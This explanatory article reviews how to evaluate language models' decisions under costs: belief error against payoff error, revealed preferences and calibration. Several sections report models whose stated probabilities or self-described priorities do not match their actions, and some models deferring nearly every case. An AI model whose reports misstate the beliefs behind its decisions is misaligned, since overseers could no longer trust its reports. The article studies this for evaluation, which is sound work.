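Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of disease, and the loss is 2 for a needless referral and 8 for a missed case. Both losses are double the hospital's usual penalties, so the referral threshold is still 20%. Referring the patient has an expected loss of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and not referring has an expected loss of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The model should refer, and if it doesn't, its regret is 1.0.

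| Reported chance | Action it implies | Action taken | Belief loss | Remainder | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Don't refer | Don't refer | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 35% | Refer | Don't refer | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 15% | Don't refer | Refer | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 35% | Refer | Refer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two models make the same bad decision, but one needs a better estimate and the other needs to act on the estimate it has. The third model reports a probability that is too low, but acts against it and correctly refers the patient. If a developer trained this model to follow its own reports, it would send the patient home.

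The last model's report is off by five percentage points, which adds no regret because 30% and 35% are both above the threshold. A report of 95% would add none either. But with penalties of 6 and 4, the threshold would be 60%, and acting on a report of 95% would produce a regret of 3.0. Evaluators therefore need to try several pairs of penalties. Sun and colleagues used nine pairs, with thresholds from 10% to 90%.

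Errors can also cancel out when averaged. If half of a model's decisions are like the second row and half are like the third, its average belief loss is 0.5, its average remainder is 0 and its average regret is 0.5. A model that always followed its reports could have the same averages, but this one contradicted its report every time. The evaluator should also count how often the model's action matches its report.

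### Results when the true odds are known

In Sun and colleagues' main test, a model saw a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and then judged a new case. The chance of a positive outcome depended only on how many features were present. With no features, the model only had to count the positive outcomes among 50 rows, but with five it had to sort through 300 rows.

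GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning had zero regret at every threshold when there were no features or only one. So did Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning. The table gives some results for harder versions. Sun and colleagues divided each regret by the largest possible regret for that pair of penalties, so the 1.0 in the example above would become 0.125.

| Model and reasoning effort | Belief loss, 3 features | Remainder, 3 features | Belief loss, 5 features | Remainder, 5 features |
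|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, none | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, minimal | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.011 | 0.034 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, high | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.026 | −0.010 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, none | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
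| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, none | 0.017 | 0.131 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

Reasoning mostly reduced the remainder, while extra features mostly increased belief loss. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a small remainder even without reasoning. Gemini 3.5 Flash made errors that cancelled out. With five features, its total regret of 0.016 was the lowest of all the models, although its reported probabilities were worse than most.

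Reasoning also appears to have made some reports worse. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with five features, belief loss rose from 0.011 to 0.022. This may be because the prompt never said that only the number of features mattered, so a careful reader might look for past cases with exactly the same features as the new one. If two of the five features are present, only about five rows match exactly, while 50 have the same number of features. In a second analysis, Sun and colleagues took the frequency among exact matches as the true probability. Flash Lite's belief loss then fell to about 0.003 with high reasoning but rose to about 0.026 with minimal reasoning, and GPT-5.5's total regret with medium reasoning fell from 0.021 to roughly zero.

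Much of the belief loss in the strongest models therefore came from a different assumption about the data, not from poor counting. Adding a sentence to the prompt to explain how the features work might fix this, but more practice at estimation wouldn't.

### What the remainder can't separate

It is tempting to call the remainder "payoff error", as if it measured how badly a model applies the penalties. But the model that reports 35% and doesn't refer has several possible explanations:

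- It may have believed the chance was below 20% when it made the decision, and reported a different belief in the other conversation.
- It may give a missed case less than about 46% of its stated weight, which would raise its threshold above 35%.
- It may have swapped the penalties, miscalculated or made a random slip.

Belief loss is ambiguous too. A model that believes the probability is 35%, reports 15% and refers the patient gets the same figures as the third row of the first table, even though only its report is wrong.

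A model with one belief about a case should switch from acting to not acting only once as the threshold rises. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning always did so, but Qwen 3.6 without reasoning did so in only 45% of cases with five features. Noise or a failure to apply the penalties can explain more than one switch, but a single hidden belief that differs from the one the model reports can't.

Sun and colleagues' test of GPT-5.5 with the probability supplied also helps here. The number was the model's own report, and with medium reasoning the average remainder fell from 0.0043 to 0.0003. Most of it had therefore come from a mismatch between the reported belief and the one behind the decision, since the model could apply the penalties to a number it had in front of it. Without reasoning, the remainder was 0.018 before and 0.022 after. That points to difficulty in applying the penalties, unless the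 model disregarded the number. (Supplying a probability can also change how a model weighs the errors.)

An evaluator could also sort the contradictions by direction. If a model nearly always errs by failing to refer, it may be giving missed cases too little weight. If it errs equally often in both directions, noise or poor arithmetic is a more likely cause.

### What training one part does to the other

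The split also helps explain Sun and colleagues' training results. One of their tasks was to decide whether to issue a hail warning, using descriptions generated from an expert-built weather model. The table shows how four kinds of training changed Qwen3-8B's results when it gave probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. Negative changes in belief loss and total regret are improvements.

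| What training rewarded | Belief loss | Remainder | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate probabilities | −0.125 | +0.101 | −0.024 |
| Good decisions | −0.020 | −0.165 | −0.184 |
| Both, in separate conversations | −0.136 | −0.023 | −0.159 |
| An accurate probability, then an action that follows from it | −0.136 | +0.128 | −0.008 |

If a model's decisions stay the same, so does its total regret, and any fall in belief loss raises the remainder by the same amount. The larger remainder in the first row therefore doesn't mean that the model got worse at applying the penalties. Suppose a model reports 15% and doesn't refer the patient, and after training it reports 30% and still doesn't refer. The patient is no better off, because the loss of 1.0 has only moved from belief loss to the remainder.

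The fourth kind of training barely changed decisions made in a separate conversation, but it reduced total regret by 0.122 when the model gave its probability before deciding. The model had apparently learned to act on a probability already in the conversation. A hospital that plans to ask only for decisions would gain little from this training unless it changed the prompt to ask for the probability first.

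Rewarding good decisions had the opposite weakness. The improvement of 0.184 shrank to 0.032 when the model had to report a probability first, perhaps because it then acted on its poor report. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to choose actions from the evidence without forming a probability. But on a clinical task, the same kind of training also improved choices when the researchers added an option to defer that the model had not seen in training. Deferring makes sense only at intermediate risk, so the model may have learned to judge risk better and used that judgment in its decisions without reporting it.

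A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, mostly followed the same pattern. On the hail task, though, rewarding accurate probabilities made its decisions worse, raising total regret by 0.042 in a single conversation and 0.228 in separate ones. The 0.228 figure may be unreliable, because the reported fall in belief loss was 0.053 in one format and 0.466 in the other, even though the belief question was the same in both.

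A cheaper fix than training is to ask the model for a probability and have an ordinary program apply the penalties. This removes the remainder of the regret and leaves the belief loss, so the split predicts whether the fix will help. With five features, it would reduce the regret of GPT-5.5 without reasoning from 0.034 to 0.015. It would raise the regret of Gemini 3.5 Flash with high reasoning from 0.016 to 0.026, because that model's decisions were better than the ones its reported probabilities would have produced.

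### Beliefs that move with the stakes

An evaluator who doesn't know the true probability can still check a model's answers against each other. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues took 200 cases from 20 public datasets, on subjects such as loan applications and machine failures, and rewrote them as prose. Six small models, three from the Gemma 4 family and three from Qwen3.5, first estimated each probability from the evidence alone. In a new conversation, they saw the same evidence along with a decision to make, and gave both a probability and an action. The decision thresholds ranged from 9% to 91%, and eight wordings presented the payoffs in different ways, including as an insurance premium, a bet and a flat fee.

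This design separates two faults. If the second probability differs from the first, introducing the decision has changed the reported belief. If the action contradicts the probability given in the same response, the model hasn't applied the stated penalties to that probability, and a change of belief between conversations can't explain the mismatch.

Without reasoning, the models contradicted themselves in a quarter to a half of decisions, and this rate barely fell with model size. With reasoning, the rate fell to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models but was still 15% to 50% for the others, even when the prompt included a worked example.

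Measuring the first fault requires an allowance for sampling noise. Yamin and colleagues average five estimates from the first stage and compare them with one from the second. If σ₁ is the spread of single answers in the first stage and σ₂ is the spread in the second, the average gap that noise alone would produce is about

√(2/π) × √(σ₂² + σ₁²/5)

If both spreads are 10 percentage points, noise accounts for an average gap of 8.7 points. To remove this noise, the researchers subtract its square from the square of the measured gap, then take the square root. A measured gap of 20 points becomes √(20² − 8.7²), or about 18 points.

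After this correction, introducing the payoffs moved the models' probabilities by 16 to 24 points without reasoning and by 10 to 27 points with reasoning or a worked example. That is enough to raise a patient's estimated probability from 10% to well above the hospital's 20% threshold, so a referral that looks like a response to the penalties could come from a changed belief instead.

The measure doesn't record direction, so it doesn't show whether models raised the probability of the outcomes that were worst to miss, which would suggest that caution was affecting their beliefs. Some of the movement may have been sensible. In one version of the bet, a bookmaker offers to pay 1,000 against a stake of 100, and real bookmakers offer such odds only on events they think are unlikely. Two of the eight wordings gave only the relative size of the errors or rewards, with no such hint about the event's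 probability. Comparing them with the bets would show how much of the movement came from that hint.

Yamin and colleagues then trained each model to keep its original estimate and choose the action that followed from it. In the version without reasoning, this reduced the movement in beliefs to between 2 and 12 points. New topics made beliefs two to three times less stable but hardly affected how often actions contradicted them. When the payoffs were described in unfamiliar ways, beliefs stayed fairly stable but contradictions became more common, reaching 16% to 43% when the whole type of description was new. This is good evidence that the two faults are separate and need different training examples. However, the training can't correct a wrong estimate, because it teaches the model to keep its original one.

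### Noticing that a penalty is missing

A model can't apply a penalty that the prompt leaves out, and the same study tested whether models detect the omission. In half the cases, the researchers replaced one or both error penalties with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one stating that an intervention takes about 45 minutes. The model had to report a probability, identify any missing penalty, and make a decision only if both penalties were given.

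Untrained models answering without reasoning identified the situation correctly in 11% to 43% of cases. Always answering that nothing was missing would have scored 50%, so these models also misjudged complete prompts. Reasoning and worked examples helped the larger models, but none got above 87%.

After training, the smallest Gemma model reached 85% and the other five reached at least 93%. But these models still made the wrong choice in 12% to 27% of the complete cases. Yamin and colleagues got better results by having one trained model check for missing costs and pass the complete cases to another, trained only to decide. For five of the six pairs, this was the most accurate system overall, with both the check and any decision correct in 88% to 99% of cases.

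### Models that kept answering

In RiskEval, a test by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, ten models kept answering questions as the penalty for an error rose to 100 points. This is the most extreme case of models ignoring the stakes. Even at a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident.

Splitting the losses shows that the models had different problems. The true probability that each answer was right is unknown, but declining every question would have scored zero, so zero is a simple baseline. The table covers Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, at penalties of 10 or more. Each score is divided by the penalty plus one.

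| Model | Actual score | Score if it had followed its stated confidence | Share of the loss from not following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | −0.610 | −0.033 | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | 67% |
| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | −0.790 | −0.369 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.775 | −0.462 | 40% |

Most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's loss came from confidence that was far too high. An ordinary program that applied the penalty to Gemini's reported confidence would still have lost heavily. GPT-5-nano's average confidence was only about 51%, so a program following it would mostly have declined. Almost all of GPT-5-nano's loss is therefore remainder, the part its reported confidence doesn't explain, which could reflect a preference, an ignored instruction or poor arithmetic.

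DeepSeek's flat response to the penalty is hard to explain as a preference. Its average confidence on this exam was 76%. If it counted errors at 30% of the stated penalty, it would answer at a penalty of 10 and decline at a penalty of 100. To keep answering at 100, it would have to treat the penalty as about 3 points or less. A liking for answering could also explain the behaviour, but at a penalty of 100 it would have to be worth more than 23 right answers. A simpler explanation is a habit of always answering, whatever the penalty.

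The prompt may have encouraged that habit. It listed the score for declining but told the model to "provide your best answer". Wang and colleagues also added an instruction for the model to use its confidence when deciding whether to decline, and almost nothing changed. They concluded that unclear instructions weren't the cause. However, the prompt still asked for a best answer, so the models had two conflicting instructions.

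*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the effect of wording on twelve versions of four small open models. The prompt told the model to decline if its chance of being right was below a stated threshold. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions declined from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the same increase lowered the share by 5.5 points, which can't happen if a model applies the threshold to a fixed belief. Wording can therefore explain why models rarely decline, but not why they fail to adjust to the size of the stakes.

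Poor arithmetic doesn't explain Moon's results well, because the model didn't have to calculate the threshold, which the prompt stated as a percentage. Moon also gave the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037. Some of these models gave their own estimate about as much weight as the one supplied, which would make the results harder to interpret. Two larger models did better on this test (0.46 for Qwen3-14B and 0.31 for Phi-4), but they still barely responded to the threshold when deciding whether to answer questions themselves.

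Other models seem to have had trouble combining the steps. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) got better decisions by asking models to answer, estimate their confidence and work out the expected score in separate steps. A model that improves with this help can use the penalty but doesn't do so unprompted.

### Better results from stronger models

Larger models do respond to the stakes. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined to answer more often as the stated confidence threshold rose from 50% to 90%. A smaller test that described the same stakes as penalties gave similar results, so these models probably didn't need the threshold worked out for them.

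When the penalty was 3 or 9, all four still scored worse than a model that always declined. At a penalty of 3, that means fewer than 75% of their answers were right. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence, which would make it a belief error. But the scores alone don't show whether the models believed they were above the threshold or knew they were below it and answered anyway. Splitting the loss into belief error and payoff error would require the models' stated confidence on each question.

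*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) also found that models declined more questions as the stated threshold rose, and that their confidence predicted which ones they declined. But these models could err by declining too often. Moon notes that GPT-4o declined 47% of questions even when the threshold was only 10%. One of the study's prompts told models to be very careful and to decline if no option was clearly correct, which is almost the opposite of RiskEval's request for a best answer.

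Reasoning alone doesn't explain the better results, since two of RiskEval's ten models were reasoning versions and still kept answering. GPT-5.5 got its better results with Sun and colleagues' prompt, which presented two labels as equal options and told the model to choose the one with the lower expected cost. In RiskEval, declining was an exception to the default of answering. GPT-5.5 is also a newer model, so its results don't show how much of the difference comes from the prompt.

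The most likely explanation for RiskEval is a strong habit of answering, which the prompt reinforced, combined in some models with excessive confidence. There is little sign of a considered preference about errors. An evaluator who sees the same behaviour in another model can test this by changing the prompt one step at a time, repeating each version at several penalties:

1. Remove the request for a best answer and name declining as an ordinary reply. If the model starts to decline more as the penalty rises, the original wording was the problem.
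2. State the threshold as a percentage. If this is what makes the model respond, it couldn't work out the threshold from the penalty, or didn't try.
3. Supply the probability that the answer is right. If the model now declines when it should, its own estimate was probably too high, or it wasn't using one.

A model that still answers at every penalty after all three changes is not adjusting for the stakes. The quickest fix may be a program that applies the threshold to the model's stated confidence, after correcting those confidence scores using questions similar to the ones it will be used on. When Moon corrected the models' scores on one set of trivia questions and applied a 75% threshold to a different set, the results were worse than declining every question.

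## Inferring preferences when the payoffs are not stated

Splitting a loss into belief error and payoff error requires a prompt that states the penalties, which most real prompts don't do. A hospital is more likely to ask "Should this patient see a specialist?" and leave the model to decide how much worse a missed case is than a needless referral. The evaluator can still estimate the model's *revealed preference*, which is inferred from its choices rather than its statements about itself. The evaluator also needs the model's reported probabilities, because choices alone can't separate preferences from beliefs.

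### From a switching point to a cost ratio

The evaluator collects a probability and a decision for each of many patients, in separate conversations as before. Call the unknown cost of a needless referral F and the unknown cost of a missed case M. If *p* is the reported chance of disease, the expected losses are:

- for referring, (1 − *p*) × F
- for not referring, *p* × M

Suppose the model mostly keeps patients at home when it reports a probability below 25% and mostly refers them when it reports a higher one. At 25% the two expected losses should be equal, so 0.75 × F = 0.25 × M. The model therefore acts as if a missed case (M) were three times as bad as a needless referral (F).

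Real choices are noisy, so the switch is gradual. Evaluators therefore fit the logit formula for noisy choice. With the noise setting β fixed at 1, the formula becomes a straight line:

log odds of referring = (F + M) × *p* − F

Say the model refers 23% of the patients for whom it estimates *p* at 10%, and 77% of those for whom it estimates 40%. The log odds of referral are −1.2 and 1.2, so the line rises by 2.4 over a distance of 0.3. Its slope, F + M, is 8. Extending the line back to *p* = 0 gives −2, so F is 2 and M is 6. With hundreds of patients, a computer searches for the values of F and M that make the observed choices most likely.

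Only the ratio of 3 has a meaning. The table compares this model with a steadier one that has the same priorities.

| Reported chance of disease | Share referred, costs of 2 and 6 | Share referred, costs of 4 and 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 8% |
| 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 77% | 92% |
| 60% | 94% | nearly 100% |

Doubling the weight a model puts on each error, while also doubling the noise in its choices, would leave every choice probability unchanged. The data therefore can't show whether the steadier model puts more weight on errors or just has less noise in its choices. Abels and colleagues handled the same problem in their games by making the weights on income, equality and the environment add up to 1, then estimating the precision of choice separately. Whichever convention is used to fix the scale, an evaluator can compare how two models rank the errors but not how much weight they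 put on errors overall.

The logit formula suits language models better than it suits people. Buchanan and Foster show that it is exact when a model must answer with a single token, because the model uses the same formula to turn its internal scores into probabilities. But those scores need not be expected losses, and the result doesn't cover models that reason before they answer.

### When the reports are biased

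Suppose the same model adds ten percentage points to its belief whenever it reports a probability. Its referrals haven't changed, but the switch now appears at 35% instead of 25%. The inferred ratio falls from 3 to 65 ÷ 35, or about 1.9, and the evaluator concludes that the model gives missed cases less weight than it does. The line fits the choices as well as before, so a good fit doesn't show that the reported probabilities match the model's beliefs. In general, reports that double the odds of disease halve the inferred ratio.

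A mistaken belief doesn't cause this problem. If the model overestimates every patient's probability of illness by ten percentage points and reports that estimate honestly, its reports still match its choices, and the ratio is correct.

### Inferred and self-described priorities

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin and colleagues applied the method to the same four models and four medical tasks as in their tests of reported beliefs. The models could again diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer, so the researchers had to estimate three losses (for a false positive, a false negative and a deferral) and interpret the two ratios between them. For example, if a false positive has a loss of 1, a false negative 3 and a deferral 0.3, a model minimizes its expected loss by ruling out the condition when its probability is below 10%, diagnosing it above 70%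 and deferring in between.

The researchers then worked out what a cost-minimiser would do with each model's reported beliefs and inferred costs. They also asked the models for cost figures directly, once for the condition in general and once for each patient. The table shows how often each model's decision matched the cost-minimiser's.

| Model | Self-described costs, general | Self-described costs, per patient | Inferred costs |
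|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |

The inferred costs describe the decisions better on average, though they had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions. For Llama, their average lead almost disappears, and the model's per-patient descriptions did better in three of the four tasks, including heart disease (68.0% against 49.5%). This can happen because the fitting procedure selects the costs that make the choices most probable, which may not be the costs that produce the most matches.

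A high match rate can also be weak evidence of a model's priorities. Some models deferred almost every time, which implies a deferral cost near zero. The rule "always defer" would match nearly all of their decisions but reveal almost nothing about how they compare the two kinds of error. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning may be an example on the diabetes task, where its inferred costs matched 98.6% of its decisions and its self-described costs matched none.

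Yamin and colleagues conclude that models can't reliably describe the priorities they act on. However, they asked models what the relative costs "should be". A model, like a doctor, could recommend one set of costs for a clinic and apply another without describing itself falsely. The deferral question, which asked whether the model "can" make a decision, is open to a similar misreading. A model that answers no may be reporting that it is unsure, without having judged that deferring has little downside.

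### Prompting a model to adopt new costs

When the prompt stated the three costs, the ratios inferred from the models' decisions usually moved towards the stated ones but often missed them. The researchers measured progress in proportional steps. If a model starts with a ratio of 2 and the stated ratio is 8, moving to 4 counts as halfway. They counted a result as on target if the model moved 80% to 120% of the way, which in this example is a ratio between about 6.1 and 10.6.

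GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to hit the target, and it moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most likely to fall short, and it moved in the wrong direction in 25%. Llama was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek was the most likely to move in the wrong direction. Models moved in the wrong direction more often for the ratio between the two errors than for the cost of deferring.

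Reasoning also mattered in *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), where models made a prediction and then either acted on it or passed the case to a person. The researchers added one sentence saying that a wrong answer is four times as bad as passing the case on. The table shows how often each model then made the better choice by that standard.

| Model | No cost sentence | Cost sentence | More reasoning | Both |
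|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both the costs and space to reason about them. After training on worked examples of the cost calculation, it chose correctly almost every time, even on a subject the training didn't cover. When the prompt omitted the accuracy figure, the trained model made one up, typically between 75% and 85%. It applied the costs correctly to that figure, so the error was in its belief about accuracy.

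### Why true probabilities did not bring the expected gain

If beliefs and preferences are separate parts of a decision, an evaluator should be able to forecast the effect of changing one of them. Yamin and colleagues made such forecasts by simulation. To forecast the benefit of better information, they simulated an agent that perfectly minimised a model's inferred costs, and compared its losses under the model's reported beliefs with its losses under the true probabilities. To forecast the benefit of better priorities, they kept the beliefs and replaced the costs. They then tested the forecasts by changing the prompts and measuring how much the models' losses actually fell.

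| What the prompt supplied | Correlation with the forecast | Correlation after re-estimating the costs |
|---|---|---|
| New costs | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| True probabilities | −0.26 | 0.75 |

The forecast for new costs was useful, but the one for true probabilities was misleading, because models with a larger predicted gain tended to gain slightly less. This happened because supplying a probability also made the models defer less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. Once the simulation included the costs inferred from the new decisions, it tracked the results well.

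Costs inferred from a model's past decisions can give a wrong forecast of how much correcting its beliefs will help. In a hypothetical case, a model reports a 40% chance of disease when the true chance is 5%, and its past decisions imply costs of 1 for a false positive, 3 for a false negative and 0.04 for a deferral. With those costs, it should defer at any probability between about 1% and 96%, so correcting its belief from 40% to 5% should change nothing. But when the prompt states 5%, the model rules out the disease instead of deferring. If the hospital's own cost of deferral is 0.5, the expected loss falls from 0.5 to 0.15, a 70% reduction where the forecast was zero.

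The higher correlations in the last column, 0.75 and 0.91, are weaker evidence than they look because the researchers estimated the new costs from the same decisions whose results they then "predicted". They measure how well a set of costs can summarise behaviour after the fact, and only the correlations of 0.56 and −0.26 come from actual forecasts.

It is also uncertain whether the models' preferences changed. The inferred costs also shifted substantially when a model was given its own earlier estimate, which added no information about the patient, so the presence of a number matters, not just its accuracy. One possible explanation is the prompt's statement that the probability "has been estimated". A model might take this to mean that the analysis is finished and that deferring would reveal little more. Its belief about what deferral achieves would then have changed, but because the fitted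 formula gives deferral a fixed cost, the change would appear as a change in preference.

A prompt meant to change one part of a model's decision can also change another (an *off-target effect*). A hospital that plans to give its triage model probabilities from a statistical tool should therefore measure the model's priorities with those probabilities in the prompt.

### Contracts that a model can refuse

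The same approach can separate overconfidence from a taste for risk. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine contracts to write short computer programs. A correct program earned $1, a faulty one lost $1, and the model could decline. Before each decision, the model estimated its chance of success. The researchers mixed tasks that every model could do with tasks that none could, so each contract had a 50% chance of being one the model could complete. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average.

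A model that accepts too many contracts may overestimate its ability, or it may prefer risk. We can use its estimates to distinguish the two. The gap between its average estimate and 50% measures overconfidence. The estimate at which it switches from declining to accepting contracts shows its attitude to risk. A risk-neutral model would switch at 50%.

Barkan and colleagues found this switching point separately for each level of profit so far, since a chooser may become bolder or more careful as it wins or loses. At the switching point, accepting and declining are equally good:

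(switching point × utility after a win) + [(1 − switching point) × utility after a loss] = utility of the current profit

We can scale utility so that the utility of $0 is 0 and the utility of $1 is 1. If a model with no profit switches at 70%, then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (utility of −$1) = 0, so losing a dollar has a utility of −2.33. If it also switches at 70% with a profit of $1, then 0.7 × (utility of $2) + 0.3 × 0 = 1, so $2 has a utility of 1.43, and the second dollar adds less than half as much utility as the first.

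By this method, all the models were both risk-averse and overconfident. Some would have looked risk-seeking from their acceptances alone, because they took on so many contracts they couldn't complete. The remedy is therefore to improve their estimates rather than to warn them against gambling. The combination of risk aversion and overconfidence also explains why experience helped some models more than others. When many estimates are just above the switching point, a small drop in confidence changes many decisions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only somewhat after seeing its failures, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero.

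The researchers report that a single switching point at each profit level accounted for nearly all of the decisions. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the model gave its estimate and its decision in the same reply and could have matched the decision to the estimate. Also, if a model accepts 95% of contracts, the rule "accept everything" correctly predicts 95% of its decisions.

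The risk aversion is also implausibly strong for an attitude to money. A chooser that always switched from declining to accepting at a 70% chance of success would value its tenth dollar at about one two-thousandth of its first. A simpler possible explanation is the prompt's instruction to decline any contract the model was "not confident" about. The models may also have reported more confidence than they had. A risk-neutral model that reported 70% when it believed its chance was 50% would look both overconfident and risk-averse, as every model in the study did. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that the reported confidence may not be the confidence that guides decisions. The poor profits of models such as GPT-4.1 suggest that their overconfidence is real. Sonnet 3.5 is harder to judge, because its acceptance rate became realistic while its reported confidence stayed too high.

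Changing the payoffs would help separate these explanations. Suppose a model switches at a reported 70% when it can win or lose $1, and the evaluator then raises the reward for success to $3.

| Explanation for switching at 70% | Expected switching point with the $3 reward |
|---|---|
| Each extra dollar is worth much less than the last | 59% |
| The model is risk-neutral but reports 20 points too high | 45% |
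| The model follows an instruction to accept only when confident | 70% |

### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred models' preferences from their choices. They first told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, in cases such as hotel bookings and loan applications, and estimated the accuracy at which each model would pass half its cases to a person. The prompt didn't say how bad it was to make a mistake or to bother a person, so this point reflects the model's own weighting of the two. GPT-5-mini switched at about 53%, as if a mistake were about twice as bad as bothering a person. GPT-5-nano switched at 91%, as if it were about 11 times as bad. For two models the estimate was above 100%, which no weighting can produce. These models passed most cases to a person whatever the stated accuracy, so the researchers had to extend a straight line beyond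 the data.

The researchers then removed the accuracy figure. If a model passed on as many cases as it had when told its accuracy was 85%, they inferred that it thought it was 85% accurate. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while true accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate and was also among the most reluctant to act, so confidence and caution are separate traits. Errors also varied widely around these averages. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, estimating 80% against a true 78%, but its errors ranged from 38 points too low on some loan decisions to 27 points too high on some comments.

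This method avoids asking models for probabilities, but it assumes that removing the figure changes only the model's belief. Yamin and colleagues' results cast doubt on that, because their models deferred more when the prompt gave no probability. Suppose a model switches from deferring to deciding at 75% when the prompt includes a figure and at 85% when it doesn't. If the model defers on half its cases without the figure, the method gives a self-estimate of 75% when the model's actual self-estimate is 85%. The models may therefore be even more overconfident than the study suggests.

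### What the fitted costs can absorb

A sceptic could object that the inferred costs merely reflect whatever the reported beliefs leave out. If the reported belief differs from the belief behind the choice, the formula can account for the difference only through the costs and the noise.

Yamin and colleagues checked how sensitive the inferred ratios were to the reported probabilities. Replacing a single report per patient with the average of five typically changed the ratios by less than 2%. Adding random errors of about five percentage points changed them by at most 2.5%, although this was a mild test, since repeated reports already differed by 9 to 11 points. The researchers also asked for probabilities with the costs stated in the prompt. For most models the ratios stayed close to the originals, but Llama's reports moved by 22 points, compared with 10 for repetition alone, and its ratios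 shifted the most. DeepSeek's reports moved by 16 points, compared with 9. Reports that change with the stakes in this way probably partly reflect preferences.

The checks deal well with random error and fairly well with wording, but they can't reveal a bias that every version of the question shares, and averaging the reports doesn't remove it. A consistent distortion also passes the tests of reported beliefs that Yamin and colleagues proposed in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. An evaluator who lacks the kind of extra data that Tsakas proposes can at least publish a range. If the reports might overstate or understate the odds by up to a factor of two, an inferred ratio of 3 could mean anything from 1.5 to 6. That range excludes 1, so the evaluator can still rule out that the model treats the two errors as equally bad.

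There may also be no single set of costs to find. The fitting procedure returns a ratio even for a model that has no consistent priorities. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested models' judgments of what a person would pay for things. If a model estimates that the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that $10 would compensate them for swapping the better item for the worse. The judgments departed from this consistency, which suggests that no single utility function can faithfully summarise them. The test used amounts stated on someone else's behalf, so the result may not carry over to a model's own choices.

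Abels and colleagues' evidence is closer to the triage problem. They gave three models 15 tests of social and environmental preferences, ten established and five new. The preferences inferred from these tests did not consistently predict how the models behaved in the study's games, but those inferred from one game helped predict behavior in another. This may be because simple choices bring out one concern at a time, while the games required the models to weigh several at once.

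For the hospital, this means estimating the costs from realistic referral decisions instead of a separate questionnaire. To check whether a single cost ratio describes the model at all, the evaluator can fit the costs on half of the patients and predict the model's referrals for the other half. Predicting the referrals again after rewording the prompt is a harder test, which shows whether the ratio describes the model generally or only its behavior under the original prompt.

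## How single rationality scores mix different causes

The checks described so far give many figures for each model, but people choosing between models often want one. A *composite index* combines several measures into a single score. Suppose an evaluator marks three triage models from 0 to 1 on how accurate their beliefs are, how well they follow the stated penalties and how well they understand the task, then averages each model's three marks.

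| Model | Belief accuracy | Following stated payoffs | Comprehension | Average | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Fuller evidence or a correction to its probabilities |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Clearer priorities, or a program that applies the penalties |
| C | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | A rewritten prompt |

A hospital that sees only the average score of 0.7 can't tell what to fix. Multiplying the marks or taking the lowest one doesn't help, because every model has a product of 0.288 and a lowest mark of 0.4. Unequal weights do separate the models, but then the ranking depends on the weights. If belief accuracy counts for half and the other two marks for a quarter each, Model B comes first with 0.75. If following the payoffs counts for half instead, Model B comes last with 0.625. A hospital that plans to have an ordinary program apply the penalties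 could reasonably give the mark for following the payoffs no weight, but a hospital that needs the model to apply them could not.

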